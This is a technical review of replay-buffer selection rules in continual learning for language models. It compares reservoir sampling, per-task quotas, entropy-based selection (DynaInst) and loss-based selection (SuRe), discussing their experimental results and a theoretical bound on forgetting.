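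1. Items 1 and 2 take the two places.
2. Item 3 enters with probability 2/3 and replaces one of the two stored items at random. Item 1 therefore loses its place with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and keeps it with probability 2/3.
3. Item 4 enters with probability 2/4. Each stored item now has a 3/4 chance of surviving, so item 1 is still in the buffer with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The same is true of items 2 and 3.
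4. Item 5 enters with probability 2/5. Each stored item survives with probability 4/5, and 1/2 × 4/5 = 2/5.

All five items now have the same 2/5 chance of being in the buffer. After $n$ items, a buffer with $M$ places holds each of them with probability $M/n$, regardless of when it arrived. The basic rule needs one random number per item, while Vitter's faster versions calculate how many items to skip before the next one enters. With 300 places and a stream of 15,000 examples, only about 1,470 examples ever enter the buffer.

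The procedure doesn't need to know where one task ends and the next begins. *SLE-FNO* (2026), which applies continual learning to networks that model physical systems, says the procedure is widely used as a baseline because of this, and because it is simple and takes little computation.

### Why large tasks crowd out small ones

Reservoir sampling gives every example an equal chance of being kept, so tasks with more examples tend to fill more of the buffer. Suppose the buffer has two places, item 1 is the only example of task A, and items 2 to 5 belong to task B. Reservoir sampling leaves task A out of the buffer 60% of the time. A quota of one place per task would always keep item 1, along with one of task B's four items chosen at random. Similarly, if one task has 1,000 examples and another has 10,000, a 300-place reservoir holds about 27 examples of the first and 273 of the second.

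Several experiments confirm that this hurts the small task. Isele and Cosgun trained their car for 2,000 steps on right turns and then 25,000 on crossing a six-lane road. The random sample preserved performance on right turns less well than a rule that spread the stored experiences across the range of situations. In *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019), a 300-example reservoir did very badly on under-represented digit-recognition tasks, and rules that chose examples by their gradients (the weight changes each example calls for) improved average accuracy by up to 15%. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) calls reservoir sampling's faithfulness to the input distribution its "Achilles-heel" when a few classes make up most of the data.

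Even when tasks are the same size, a small reservoir can lose some of them by chance. With six equally common classes and 12 places, a given class has a (5/6)¹² ≈ 11% chance of being missing. Chaudhry and colleagues found that reservoir sampling was the best of their storage rules except when the buffer held fewer than about three examples per class. When the buffer had room for one example per class on CIFAR, a set of small photographs, reservoir sampling was 3.5% behind a rule that guaranteed every class a place. It had often evicted all examples of the earliest classes. The rules that guaranteed places finished within 0.5% of each other although they chose quite different examples, so balance mattered more than which examples represented each class.

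A sample can be both balanced and random. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) proposes a small change to the reservoir, in which a new example replaces one from the class with the most stored examples. Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, found that a class-balancing reservoir outperformed the leading rules for choosing which examples to store on highly unbalanced streams. Both methods need class labels, which tasks with free-text answers do not have. For those tasks, the developer can give each task its own reservoir and delete stored examples at random when its quota shrinks. The remaining examples are still a random sample of the task, because a random subset of a random sample is also random.

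Whether a quota gives a biased sample of the past depends on how we define the past. A plain reservoir represents the pooled data, in which a large task counts for more. Final average accuracy counts every task equally, and a balanced buffer matches that weighting. But balancing requires a task label for each example, which a plain reservoir does not need.

### Seven storing rules compared

Araujo and colleagues ran the main early comparison, on language tasks, of rules for choosing which examples to store. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had already reported that storing examples at random beat simple rules based on surprisal and on how easily the model forgets an example, but only in preliminary tests. Araujo and colleagues reused that set-up, including BERT and the 1:100 replay ratio. One task sequence had five text-classification datasets, and the other had question-answering datasets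 (SQuAD, QuAC and the two parts of TriviaQA), in which the model marks the start and end of the answer in a passage. The buffer held 10% of the data, or 57,500 of the 575,000 examples for text classification.

They ran each sequence in four task orders with five random seeds. The table gives averages over the orders. F1 measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. The training times come from a single classification run.

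| Storing rule | What it keeps | Classification accuracy (%) | Question answering (F1) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | A random sample of the whole stream | 70.99 | 57.96 | 49 |
| Naive random | A fixed share of each batch, at random | 70.29 | 57.81 | 45 |
| Minimum margin | Examples whose true class barely differs in probability from the likeliest other class | 69.68 | 57.67 | 80 |
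| Ring buffer | The latest examples of each class, or of each task in question answering | 69.45 | 58.40 | 51 |
| Maximum loss | Batches with the highest loss | 63.67 | 55.99 | 46 |
| Mean of features | Examples closest to the average internal representation of their class | 61.56 | 56.63 | 136 |
| Entropy change | Examples that arrive when entropy jumps from one batch to the next | 60.90 | 57.96 | 87 |

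In classification, the top four rules are within 1.6 points of each other, and reservoir sampling has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so their order means little. The other three are 7 to 10 points behind. Minimum margin is in the leading group even though it depends on the model's probabilities, so using a model signal does not by itself explain the lower scores. Training took 80 minutes with minimum margin and 49 with reservoir sampling, without clearly better results.

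The gaps varied widely between task orders, which the averages don't show. The loss rule scored 13.7 points below the reservoir in one order and only 0.15 below it in another. In question answering the gaps nearly disappeared, and the ring buffer, which balanced the memory across tasks in that setting, scored slightly higher than the others. The loss rule came last mainly because of one order, where it scored 44.8 against the ring buffer's 54.6. Over the other three orders, both averaged 59.7.

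Araujo and colleagues attribute the poor classification results to the loss and entropy-change rules favouring the most recent tasks, which displaced examples of earlier tasks from the buffer. One likely reason is that the loss jumps whenever new labels appear. An untrained classifier gives each of the 33 labels a probability of about 3%, for a loss of about 3.5. Once it has learned a few tasks, it gives labels it has never seen a much lower probability, so the first batches of a new task have a higher loss than anything from the first task. Question answering has no new labels to learn, which may be why the rules differed so little there.

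Araujo and colleagues plotted forgetting against memory use for only one task order. In that order, the model forgot Yahoo Answers badly even though the loss and entropy-change rules had stored many examples from it, so lack of space was not the whole problem. They suspect that the stored examples were unrepresentative of the task.

Larger buffers helped the unbalanced rules, which no longer had to overwrite examples from the early tasks. Most of the balanced rules gained nothing from the extra space, and all seven rules performed about the same when the buffer held 50% to 70% of the data. The case for random sampling over a high-loss rule is therefore strongest when storage is tight.

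Araujo and colleagues also tried local adaptation, which briefly fine-tunes the model on the stored examples most similar to each test question. It improved the results of the loss and entropy-change rules, while most of the other rules gained little. Hard examples may be more useful for adjusting the model to a similar question than for keeping it from forgetting a whole task.

### What the comparison did not test

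The loss rule in this study scored each batch of 32 examples as a whole and stored or overwrote it as a unit, so one very hard example could cause the other 31 to be stored with it. The loss of a batch probably depends more on how unfamiliar the current task is than on which of its examples are hard, and that would worsen the bias towards new tasks. Scoring whole batches is presumably also why the rule was so fast, since training computes the batch loss anyway.

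The entropy rule, which the paper calls "surprise", used the change in entropy since the previous batch. If every batch in a task has high entropy, the change is close to zero and the rule does not count them as surprising. It responds most strongly when the task changes. The score of 60.90 is therefore very weak evidence about storing the examples with the highest predictive entropy.

The reservoir also benefited because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had cut all the classification datasets to the same size. The originals differ greatly in size (AG News is a tenth as large as Yahoo Answers). A random 10% of the shortened stream contains about 11,500 examples from each task, so the reservoir was balanced without a quota. The study shows that a roughly balanced random buffer beats a badly unbalanced one filled by a score, but not how a score would do in a buffer with equal places for each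 task.

### Random replay in current work

Random selection remains common in work on much larger models. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models of up to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. It kept the old data on disk and filled a quarter or half of each batch with random draws from it. Replay at 25% was a better use of computation than a larger model, but at 50% the larger model was better. The paper praises reservoir sampling for drawing uniformly on past data, but notes that cleverer storage methods have helped when the buffer is tiny. It didn't compare random draws with any ranking of examples, so it shows that random replay works at scale but leaves open whether another method would work better.

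Chen and colleagues describe uniform replay with a fixed share of old data as "simple yet effective". *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) proposes an elaborate architecture for language models but still fills its long-term replay store by reservoir sampling.

There is also evidence for random selection from outside continual learning. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five scores of example difficulty for choosing fine-tuning data for two open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Random selection was consistently competitive and often best. Which score worked best depended on the dataset, so a developer would have to know the right one in advance. Most selection methods, including random choice, reached nearly full accuracy with half of the data. But these models learned one dataset at a time, with no earlier task to remember,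 and the examples that best teach a model may not be the ones that best prevent forgetting.

The main objection in recent work is that uniform replay uses some of its replay on examples the model still remembers and misses those it is likely to forget. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) argue this in *When to Review*. They updated TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on recent changes to Wikipedia and tested it on 500 multiple-choice questions about the older text. Accuracy was 54.3% before the update, 11.7% after training on new text alone, and 25.2% after training with uniform replay, which reserved a fifth of each batch for old examples.

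Replaying the old examples with the highest perplexity gave 27.4%, which was 2.2 points more than random replay, a difference that could easily be chance with 500 questions. A schedule that brought each example back according to how well the model had predicted it at earlier reviews reached 49.0%, far above both. All the old text remained available in this test, so the result concerns the retrieval rule and does not show that a random buffer is a poor way to decide what to store.

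### The quota reply

Supporters of scores can answer Araujo and colleagues that the scores failed because they had no quota. Without a quota, a storing rule has to compare scores computed at different points in training. An example from the first task is scored by a model that has barely started learning, while one from the fifth is scored by a model that has already learned four other tasks. These scores are not on the same scale, so the buffer may fill with examples from whichever tasks produced the larger ones. In the BERT experiments, these were the latest tasks. Hazard and colleagues have the opposite worry about their own method, that early tasks would dominate without the quota.

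When each task gets an equal share of the buffer, an example competes only with others from the same task. Hazard and colleagues rank examples by loss within these quotas and report 72.1% on the fifteen-task sequence, three points above plain reservoir sampling. On the four-task sequence the lead is only 0.3 points. Plain reservoir sampling has no quotas, and the lead shrinks when they give a random buffer the same ones.

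A quota for each task does not fix every problem with choosing examples by score. In the BERT experiments, it would have kept examples from the early tasks, but the model also forgot Yahoo Answers, which had plenty of stored examples. If those examples were unrepresentative, a quota would not have helped, because the examples would still have been chosen by score.

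## Selecting by predictive entropy

Even when every task has its own quota, a developer must decide which of the task's examples fill it. Predictive entropy has long been used to make a similar choice in active learning, the setting that also produced BALD. There, uncertainty sampling requests labels for the examples the model is least sure about. According to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022), uncertainty sampling is probably the simplest and most common strategy, and entropy is one of its three typical forms.

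The argument for replaying high-entropy examples is that they lie near the decision boundary, the line between inputs to which the model gives different answers. In a yes/no task, an example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 lies on the boundary and has an entropy of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 lies far from it and has an entropy of 0.06. If training on a later task moves the boundary slightly, the model's answers change first for the examples closest to it, so replaying those examples should help to hold the boundary in place. Low-entropy examples lie well inside the region of one answer and show what a typical case looks like.

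Predictive entropy can be computed without a correct answer, but this matters less in replay than in active learning because a replay buffer normally stores the answers too. Developers can still use entropy to score old user requests that have no recorded reply, and a wrong label does not directly affect the score. The drawback is that entropy does not use the recorded answer even when it is correct.

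Isele and Cosgun object to storing surprising examples because they show what the model has not yet learned, and this objection also applies to high-entropy examples. Uncertainty sampling in active learning looks for unusual examples, although Mok and colleagues cite active learning as a field where entropy helps to find a subset that represents the whole dataset. Entropy is not clearly the best score for active learning. Siddhant and Lipton (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, compared scores across several language tasks, datasets and models, and found that BALD usually beat classic uncertainty sampling.

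Two experiments come closer to replay, although both used the rules to choose which new examples to label. In *Active Continual Learning* (2023), Vu, Khadivi and colleagues trained a text classifier on a sequence of tasks, each with its own labelling budget. Entropy and margin did better than the other rules on sentiment classification, where every task used the same labels. On news classification, where each task added new classes, the choice of rule made no significant difference. In *Learning to Learn for Few-shot Continual Active Learning* (2023), choosing the examples the model was least confident about led to the most forgetting, and choosing at random led to the least.

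### DynaInst step by step

Mok and colleagues' method, DynaInst, dates from 2023 and has since served as a baseline for other methods. They sampled 500 training tasks from the English part of Super-NaturalInstructions and trained BART-base, a small text-to-text model, on them one after another. In the main setting each task had 100 training examples, and one round went like this:

1. Train on the new task's 100 examples and 20 old ones, for two passes.
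2. Run the model over all 100 new examples and compute the predictive entropy of each.
3. Store the 25 examples with the highest entropy and the 25 with the lowest.
4. If the buffer now holds more than 50 tasks, delete the oldest task entirely.
5. Measure ROUGE-L on the stored examples of each task and pick the ten tasks with the lowest scores.
6. Draw two stored examples at random from each of those ten tasks. These are the 20 old examples for the next round.

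DynaInst uses entropy to choose which examples to store in the buffer and measured performance to choose which tasks to replay. Every stored example of a chosen task has the same chance of replay, so Chen and colleagues' description of DynaInst as re-weighting the stored data by the difficulty of each instance is only loosely true.

The buffer holds at most 2,500 examples, 5% of the 50,000 in the sequence, and after the last task 450 of the 500 tasks have no examples in it. Choosing tasks takes a lot of computation. If the ROUGE-L scores are updated before every round, the model has to write about 2,500 answers to choose 20 examples, while training on a task involves only 240 example passes.

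DynaInst also changes the loss. With $V$ possible tokens and a predicted distribution $p$, it adds a penalty, weighted by $\gamma$, for the distance between $p$ and the uniform distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\ln V-H(p)$$

Since $\ln V$ is constant, lowering the penalty means raising the entropy $H(p)$. For the easy item with three labels, the penalty is 1.10 − 0.39 = 0.70 (from unrounded values), and for the unsure item it is zero. Mok and colleagues add this term to steer training towards wide minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, so that learning later tasks does less damage to earlier ones. The storing rule therefore ranks examples by entropy while training is raising it.

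In one task, the model judges whether a tweet is toxic. A high-entropy example that the rule stored was "Monkey see monkey doo", with the correct answer "No". The tweet has no openly toxic words, but one of its words can be a racial insult, and the writer's intent is unclear. The low-entropy example was an openly racist tweet full of swear words. Here the model was more uncertain about the tweet that a person would find harder to judge.

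### How much the entropy step adds

Mok and colleagues tested the model on 100 held-out examples from each training task and 100 from each of 119 tasks it had never seen, over five random seeds. DynaInst outscored plain sequential training and the rival continual-learning methods. They describe its performance as close to joint training's on all tasks, but this is true only of the unseen tasks. In a version with 20 examples per task, DynaInst scored 37.96 on unseen tasks and joint training 38.25, but even plain sequential training scored 36.59. On the tasks the model had trained on, DynaInst scored 34.55, plain sequential training 33.09 and joint training 43.41.

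DynaInst did little to reduce forgetting as it is usually measured, by the average drop from the best earlier ROUGE-L score. With 100 examples per task, the drop was 51.6 points, compared with 52.7 for plain sequential training. When the number of examples varied between 1 and 20, the drop was larger with DynaInst than with plain training (56.1 points against 52.6). Mok and colleagues argue that this measure suits their aim poorly, since they wanted the model to do well on new examples and new tasks.

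The DynaInst ablation compares five ways of filling the replay buffer and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. The table also includes plain sequential training, which has neither replay nor the extra loss term. The scores are ROUGE-L after all 500 tasks.

| Examples stored from each task | Trained tasks, 100 examples each | Unseen tasks, 100 examples each | Trained tasks, 1–100 examples each | Unseen tasks, 1–100 examples each |
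|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sequential training) | 33.66 | 34.08 | 30.08 | 32.39 |
| All | 34.69 | 36.45 | 34.44 | 37.18 |
| Random half | 33.08 | 34.70 | 32.44 | 34.08 |
| Half with the lowest entropy | 33.86 | 33.36 | 33.12 | 34.51 |
| Half with the highest entropy | 33.76 | 34.69 | 34.19 | 35.89 |
| A quarter from each end | 34.44 | 35.85 | 34.51 | 36.14 |

The mixture beat random storage by 1.2 to 2.1 points in all four columns, which is the best direct evidence that entropy helps in choosing what to store in a replay buffer. Storing only the highest-entropy or only the lowest-entropy examples did not work as well. The highest-entropy examples were clearly better than random storage when task sizes varied, but they only matched it on unseen tasks of equal size, where the lowest-entropy examples were 1.3 points worse than random.

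These gaps are small compared with the other fluctuations in the paper. Replaying 10, 15 or 20 tasks per round gave 35.85, 32.74 and 35.06 on unseen tasks, a three-point swing with no obvious pattern. In the first column, random storage with replay scored lower than no replay. The ablation tables give no standard deviations, so a lead of one or two points may be partly due to chance, although the lead appears in every column.

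Step 5 also uses the stored examples to measure how well the model performs each task. Storing only low-entropy examples would probably make most tasks look easy, while storing only high-entropy ones would make them look hard. The mixture may have worked best partly because it gave a fairer estimate of which tasks needed replay. Mok and colleagues did not separate this effect from the benefit of replaying the mixture itself. They found that picking tasks by their current ROUGE-L worked 0.8 to 2.1 points better than picking those whose ROUGE-L had changed most.

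Mok and colleagues attribute the result to the mixture best representing each task, but taking 25 examples from each end discards the 50 in the middle. *Rethinking Data Selection* measures how well a subset represents the full data by clustering the training examples using the model's internal representations, then comparing each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the full data. Random selection always had the closest match, and accuracy tended to be lower when the match was poorer (correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.90). The paper did not test entropy or a mixture of extremes, so DynaInst's subsets may match better than those chosen by the difficulty scores it tested.

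### Confident mistakes

As the mislabelled item showed, entropy can be low when the model is wrong. Language models often make confident mistakes. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models give false answers with high certainty, and that some of these errors recur across different settings. *HACK* (2025) found that when models answered falsely despite having the right knowledge, between 9% and 43% of the false answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

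When a model gets an example confidently wrong, it may have forgotten the example, in which case replay helps, or the label may be wrong, in which case replay does harm. A rule that stores the highest-entropy examples would store neither kind, while DynaInst's low-entropy half would store both. Mok and colleagues acknowledge that they did not deal with noisy training data.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why such examples matter for forgetting. The paper studies ordinary fine-tuning without a replay buffer and focuses on "confident conflicts", which are tokens with both low entropy and a low probability for the correct answer. Leaving out the tokens in the bottom 15% on both measures prevented most of the usual loss of general ability.

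Their explanation is that these tokens require the largest weight changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the recorded answer. For the mislabelled item (0.02, 0.97, 0.01, with A recorded as correct), the gradient is (−0.98, 0.97, 0.01), and its length is 1.38. The unsure item's gradient has a length of 0.81 and the easy item's 0.12.

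Diao and colleagues' method multiplies each token's loss by its entropy, scaled to between 0 and 1. With three labels, and the weight treated as a constant when computing the gradient, the mislabelled item gets a weight of 0.14, which shrinks its gradient to 0.19. The unsure item keeps a weight of 1.00 and a gradient of 0.81. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on maths lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 4.6 points with the ordinary loss and by 1.0 with the entropy weights. Its maths scores were almost the same, at 69.4 with the ordinary loss and 69.3 with the entropy weights. Results for models of 9 and 32 billion parameters went in the same direction.

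Applying the same weighting to replay would reduce the effect of labelling errors in the buffer. It would also reduce the effect of correctly labelled examples that the model now gets confidently wrong, which are the ones that most need replaying.

### Several good answers

Entropy has the opposite problem on open-ended tasks, where it can be high even though the model can do the task well. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" has many correct answers, and if the model spreads its probability evenly over eight of them, the entropy is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. If a question has one correct answer and the model splits its probability evenly between two candidates, the entropy is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A rule that selects the highest-entropy examples would store the desert question, though the model has nothing to learn from it.

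*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect with 539 questions, each rewritten in three forms: one with a single correct answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. The researchers tested how well 16 uncertainty scores separated good answers from bad on five models, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average entropy per token scored 0.59 on questions with a single answer and 0.41 on questions with several. Semantic entropy counts different wordings of the same answer as one, but this doesn't help when the correct answers differ in meaning, and its score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

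Vague questions caused the reverse error. The models usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong, and an entropy rule would treat these badly specified examples as easy.

Active learning ran into the same difficulty with generated text. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Multiple Correct Outputs* (2019) reported that uncertainty sampling was no better than random sampling when several outputs were correct. *DUAL* (2025) similarly reports that, on most text-generation tasks other than translation, simple baselines such as random sampling often win.

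DynaInst's quotas keep open-ended tasks from crowding out classification tasks. Within a task such as writing titles, though, the high-entropy half may still consist mostly of texts that suit many titles.

Selecting high-entropy examples also worked badly for ordinary fine-tuning. *InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) selected 10% of a training set by average entropy per token. On maths, the average benchmark score was 29.8 with the lowest-entropy examples, 24.0 with those in the middle and 21.6 with the highest, compared with 27.1 for training on all the data. The order was the same for general instructions. Uncertainty sampling would recommend the reverse, although these models had no earlier task to retain.

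### Entropy relative to a reference

One way to handle open-ended answers is to measure how entropy changes with training. The desert question has high entropy before and after training, so subtracting one value from the other should remove most of the entropy that comes from the question itself. Su and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on a random 10% of the data, then subtract each example's entropy under the copy from its entropy under the original model. They discard the examples whose loss changed most or least and select those with the lowest entropy difference from the rest.

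Subtracting a reference entropy and filtering on loss raised the maths score from 29.8, for plain lowest entropy, to 31.6. Without the filter the score was 29.1, so subtracting a reference entropy did not help on its own. The filter needs the correct answers, so the method loses the advantage of working without them.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, use a change in entropy to decide how strongly to replay, while the old examples themselves come from random batches. Their method, ECHO, measures the pretrained model's average entropy $H_{\text{ref}}$ on a set of general instructions. During fine-tuning it tracks a smoothed average $\bar H_t$ on the replayed batches and sets the weight on the old data's loss to

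$$\lambda_t=0.5+5\,\lvert \bar H_t-H_{\text{ref}}\rvert$$

with a maximum of 10. A deviation of 0.056, the average in Wu and colleagues' trial runs, gives a weight of 0.78. The absolute value matters because a model can become too confident as well as too unsure. Computing the entropy adds almost no cost, since the model produces the necessary probabilities anyway.

The evidence that entropy gives early warning of forgetting is suggestive. Across 32 training configurations of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, a larger deviation at step 20 correlated with a lower MMLU score at step 150 (r = −0.62). The reported p-value of 0.014 is consistent with 15 runs, not 32, so the correlation may rest on fewer runs than described.

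ECHO matched or beat replay with a fixed weight on the new tasks in all 21 configurations that Wu and colleagues compared. Its effect on forgetting varied much more. On Qwen3-8B, MMLU was 74.6 with ECHO and 61.6 with fixed replay, but on Gemma2-9B the scores were 70.0 and 69.5. Each of these scores comes from a single run. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, MMLU fell by 3.7 points with ECHO, 6.3 with no replay, and 0.8 with a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of a stored copy of the original. The model learned the new tasks better with ECHO than with that penalty.

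Wu and colleagues say that matching the original entropy is necessary but not sufficient for matching the original predictions. For example, if fine-tuning turned version 1 of the model into version 2, the model would no longer answer the disputed item correctly, but its entropy on that item would stay at 0.39.

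## Selecting by loss

Ranking old examples by loss selects the confident mistakes that selecting for high entropy misses. Araujo and colleagues found that choosing high-loss examples did badly without a quota for each task. The strongest evidence for choosing high-loss examples comes from Hazard and colleagues, whose method SuRe (surprise-prioritised replay) ranks examples by loss within such quotas.

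Hazard and colleagues argue that high-loss sequences are the ones the model has learned least and forgets most easily, often because they are rare or lie where tasks interfere with each other most. Most other examples have a low loss and a small gradient, so replaying them barely changes the weights. High-loss examples have large gradients, so a small buffer of them should give more protection per replayed example. They also cite neuroscience research that links surprise to which memories the brain keeps and replays.

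But the least learned examples are not always the easiest to forget. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 and the nearest rival 0.40, the loss is only 0.80, but a small change in the weights can make the model's answer wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91, but the model already gets the example wrong, so accuracy on it can't fall. Ranking by loss favours the second example, so Isele and Cosgun's objection to storing surprising examples applies here too.

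### How SuRe fills the buffer

In the fifteen-task sequence, where the buffer has 300 places, each new task goes like this:

1. Before training on the task, run the model over all 1,000 examples and compute each sequence's average loss per token.
2. Divide the 300 places equally among the tasks so far, including the new one.
3. Fill the new task's quota with its highest-loss examples, and cut each earlier task down to the highest-loss examples it already has in the buffer.
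4. Train on the new task in batches of 64, adding 32 examples from the buffer at regular intervals.

Loss is used only to choose which examples the buffer stores, and the draws in step 4 don't depend on it. The paper gives a replay ratio of 1:2, but its appendix describes replay at every second step, which would make the ratio 1:4 with these batch sizes.

Because scoring comes before training, a high score means that the example is unfamiliar to a model that has not yet seen the task, not that the model failed to learn it during training. Scoring after training fits the "least learned" argument better and gave slightly higher accuracy on fifteen tasks (73.1% versus 72.1%).

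The selection also becomes more extreme as the quotas shrink. The first task starts with its 300 highest-loss examples, 30% of its data, but keeps only the top 10% after the third task and the top 2% after the fifteenth. By the end of the sequence, every task is left with a small fraction of its examples, the most unusual ones.

### Results on T5 and Llama

The table gives final average accuracy for T5-large, averaged over three task orders. "Averaged weights" means that the model is tested with a copy of the LoRA weights that moves 0.5% of the way towards the working weights after every training step. Using this copy further improves accuracy with either buffer.

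| Method | 4 tasks (%) | 15 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 76.9 | 69.1 |
| Highest loss, with quotas | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| Reservoir sampling, averaged weights | 77.8 | 72.5 |
| Highest loss, averaged weights | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| All tasks together | 80.0 | 76.3 |

On fifteen tasks, storing by loss beat reservoir sampling in every task order, by 2.7 to 3.3 points. On four tasks, it led by 0.2 and 0.4 points in two orders and trailed by 0.1 in the third. Hazard and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting, which they say is worse with many varied tasks that each have little data, so selection can help more. The quotas account for some of the fifteen-task lead.

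Hazard and colleagues also report less forgetting, which they measure as average minus final performance. On fifteen tasks, forgetting fell from 3.8 points with reservoir sampling to 2.7 with selection by loss, and on four tasks it fell from 3.9 to 1.0. The four-task improvement is less impressive than it looks, because most of it came from a drop in average performance, from 80.8% to 78.2%, while final accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

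Loss-based storage had a much larger effect in a trial with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On the fifteen tasks, ordinary replay reached 50.5% and loss-based storage 68.5%, close to the 69.1% of joint training. On the four tasks, the scores were 65.8% and 72.3%. Hazard and colleagues call these results preliminary because they had enough computing power for only one task order per benchmark. An 18-point gap over three runs is unlikely to be chance, but a single task order is weak evidence of how large the gap would usually be.

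Training settings can matter as much as the choice of examples. When Hazard and colleagues repeated the T5 experiment with settings from another paper, SuRe's fifteen-task accuracy without weight averaging rose from 72.1% to 77.3%. That gain is larger than SuRe's lead over reservoir sampling, and they report no results for a random buffer with the new settings.

On raw text, choosing which examples to store by their loss made almost no difference. In the trial on five academic domains, average perplexity was 15.72 with high-loss replay and 15.66 with random replay. High-loss replay did better on chemistry and philosophy and worse on biology and physical science.

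### Scoring the label or the whole sequence

SuRe scores the whole sequence, although classification only requires the model to get the label right. Hazard and colleagues tested ranking examples by the loss on the label alone. Accuracy fell to 61.2% on fifteen tasks and 64.9% on four, well below reservoir sampling in both cases.

They think the buffer filled with a few surprising classes while other classes never entered it. This could happen when the model scores examples before training on them. Suppose a task has the answers "yes" and "no", and the untrained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for nearly every example. The loss is then 0.22 whenever the correct answer is "yes" and 1.61 whenever it is "no", so the highest-loss examples are all "no". Replaying them teaches the model to answer "no" to everything. A quota for each class would prevent this in tasks that have classes.

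Scoring the whole sequence avoids the imbalance, but the ranking then depends almost entirely on how unusual the text is and hardly at all on whether the model can do the task. Suppose a review has 99 tokens of text, with an average loss of 3.0, and a one-token label. The average loss over the whole sequence is 2.97 if the model gives the label a probability of 0.90, and 3.01 if it gives the label a probability of 0.02. Another review with rarer words, whose text has an average loss of 3.2, scores 3.17 even if the model labels it correctly.

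(The paper's formula also leaves open how T5 gets a loss for the input text, since one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes only the answer.)

This weakens the argument that SuRe stores what the model has learned least. Its buffers may do well partly because unusual texts occur in every class, which would keep the buffers roughly balanced across classes. Loss on text is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Replay on Demand* found that, for Qwen3.5 models, changes in loss corresponded only weakly to drops in task performance, especially on reasoning tasks.

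Selecting examples by average loss per token worked better than selecting by total loss, scoring 74.2% against 72.8% on fifteen tasks. This is what one would expect if total loss favours long texts regardless of difficulty.

Hazard and colleagues also tried recomputing an example's loss each time the model replayed it, so that examples it had learned would lose their places when the quotas shrank. Accuracy was lower than with fixed scores, at 71.4% against 72.1% on fifteen tasks and 74.7% against 77.2% on four. This is probably because replay itself lowers the loss of the stored examples. A low score may mean that replay is working, and the model could forget the example once it is discarded. The examples that keep high scores after many replays include those the model cannot learn.

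### The bound on forgetting

Hazard and colleagues support the method with a theoretical bound that splits forgetting into separate sources. Let $P$ be the mixture of all past tasks, each with equal weight, and let $q$ be the distribution of examples in the buffer. The mismatch between them is

$$D(P,q)=\sup_{\theta}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\ell(\theta;z)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\,\ell(\theta;z)\Big|$$

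Here $\theta$ ranges over the weights that training might reach, and $\ell(\theta;z)$ is the loss on example $z$. For each such model, we take the average loss on the past data and on the buffer, and $D$ is the largest gap between the two. If $D$ is small, the loss on the buffer is a good stand-in for the loss on everything the model has learned. The bound on expected forgetting is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{forgetting}]\;\le\;A\,D(P,q)\;+\;B\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu N}\;+\;C\,\Delta$$

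- $A\,D(P,q)$ is the selection error, which depends on what the buffer stores.
- $B\,\sigma^2/(\mu N)$ is the integration error. It comes from the noise $\sigma^2$ in training on small batches, over $N$ steps, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum.
- $C\,\Delta$ reflects how far the best weights move from one task to the next.

The bound holds only near the path that training takes, and it assumes that the loss surface there is smooth and has no flat regions away from the minimum. It mainly implies that a better buffer and less noisy training should help separately. The T5 results fit this well. On fifteen tasks, storing by loss added 3.0 points, averaging the weights added 3.4, and doing both added 6.0. The Llama results don't fit, because averaging lowered the fifteen-task score with either buffer.

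The integration term also contains an error. The averaged copy keeps a share $\beta$ = 0.995 of its old value at each step, and the paper sets $B$ to $1/(1-\beta)$, which makes the noise term 200 times larger. But the paper also says that averaging makes this term about 200 times smaller. That is more plausible, since averaging over many steps cancels noise, so the formula for $B$ is probably inverted.

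### Does storing high-loss examples reduce the mismatch?

The bound favours SuRe only if a buffer of high-loss examples has a smaller mismatch $D$ than a random one. Hazard and colleagues write in the main text that storing high-loss examples "directly reduces" $D$. In the appendix they concede that a general proof would need further assumptions about the loss and the data, and they rely on experiments instead.

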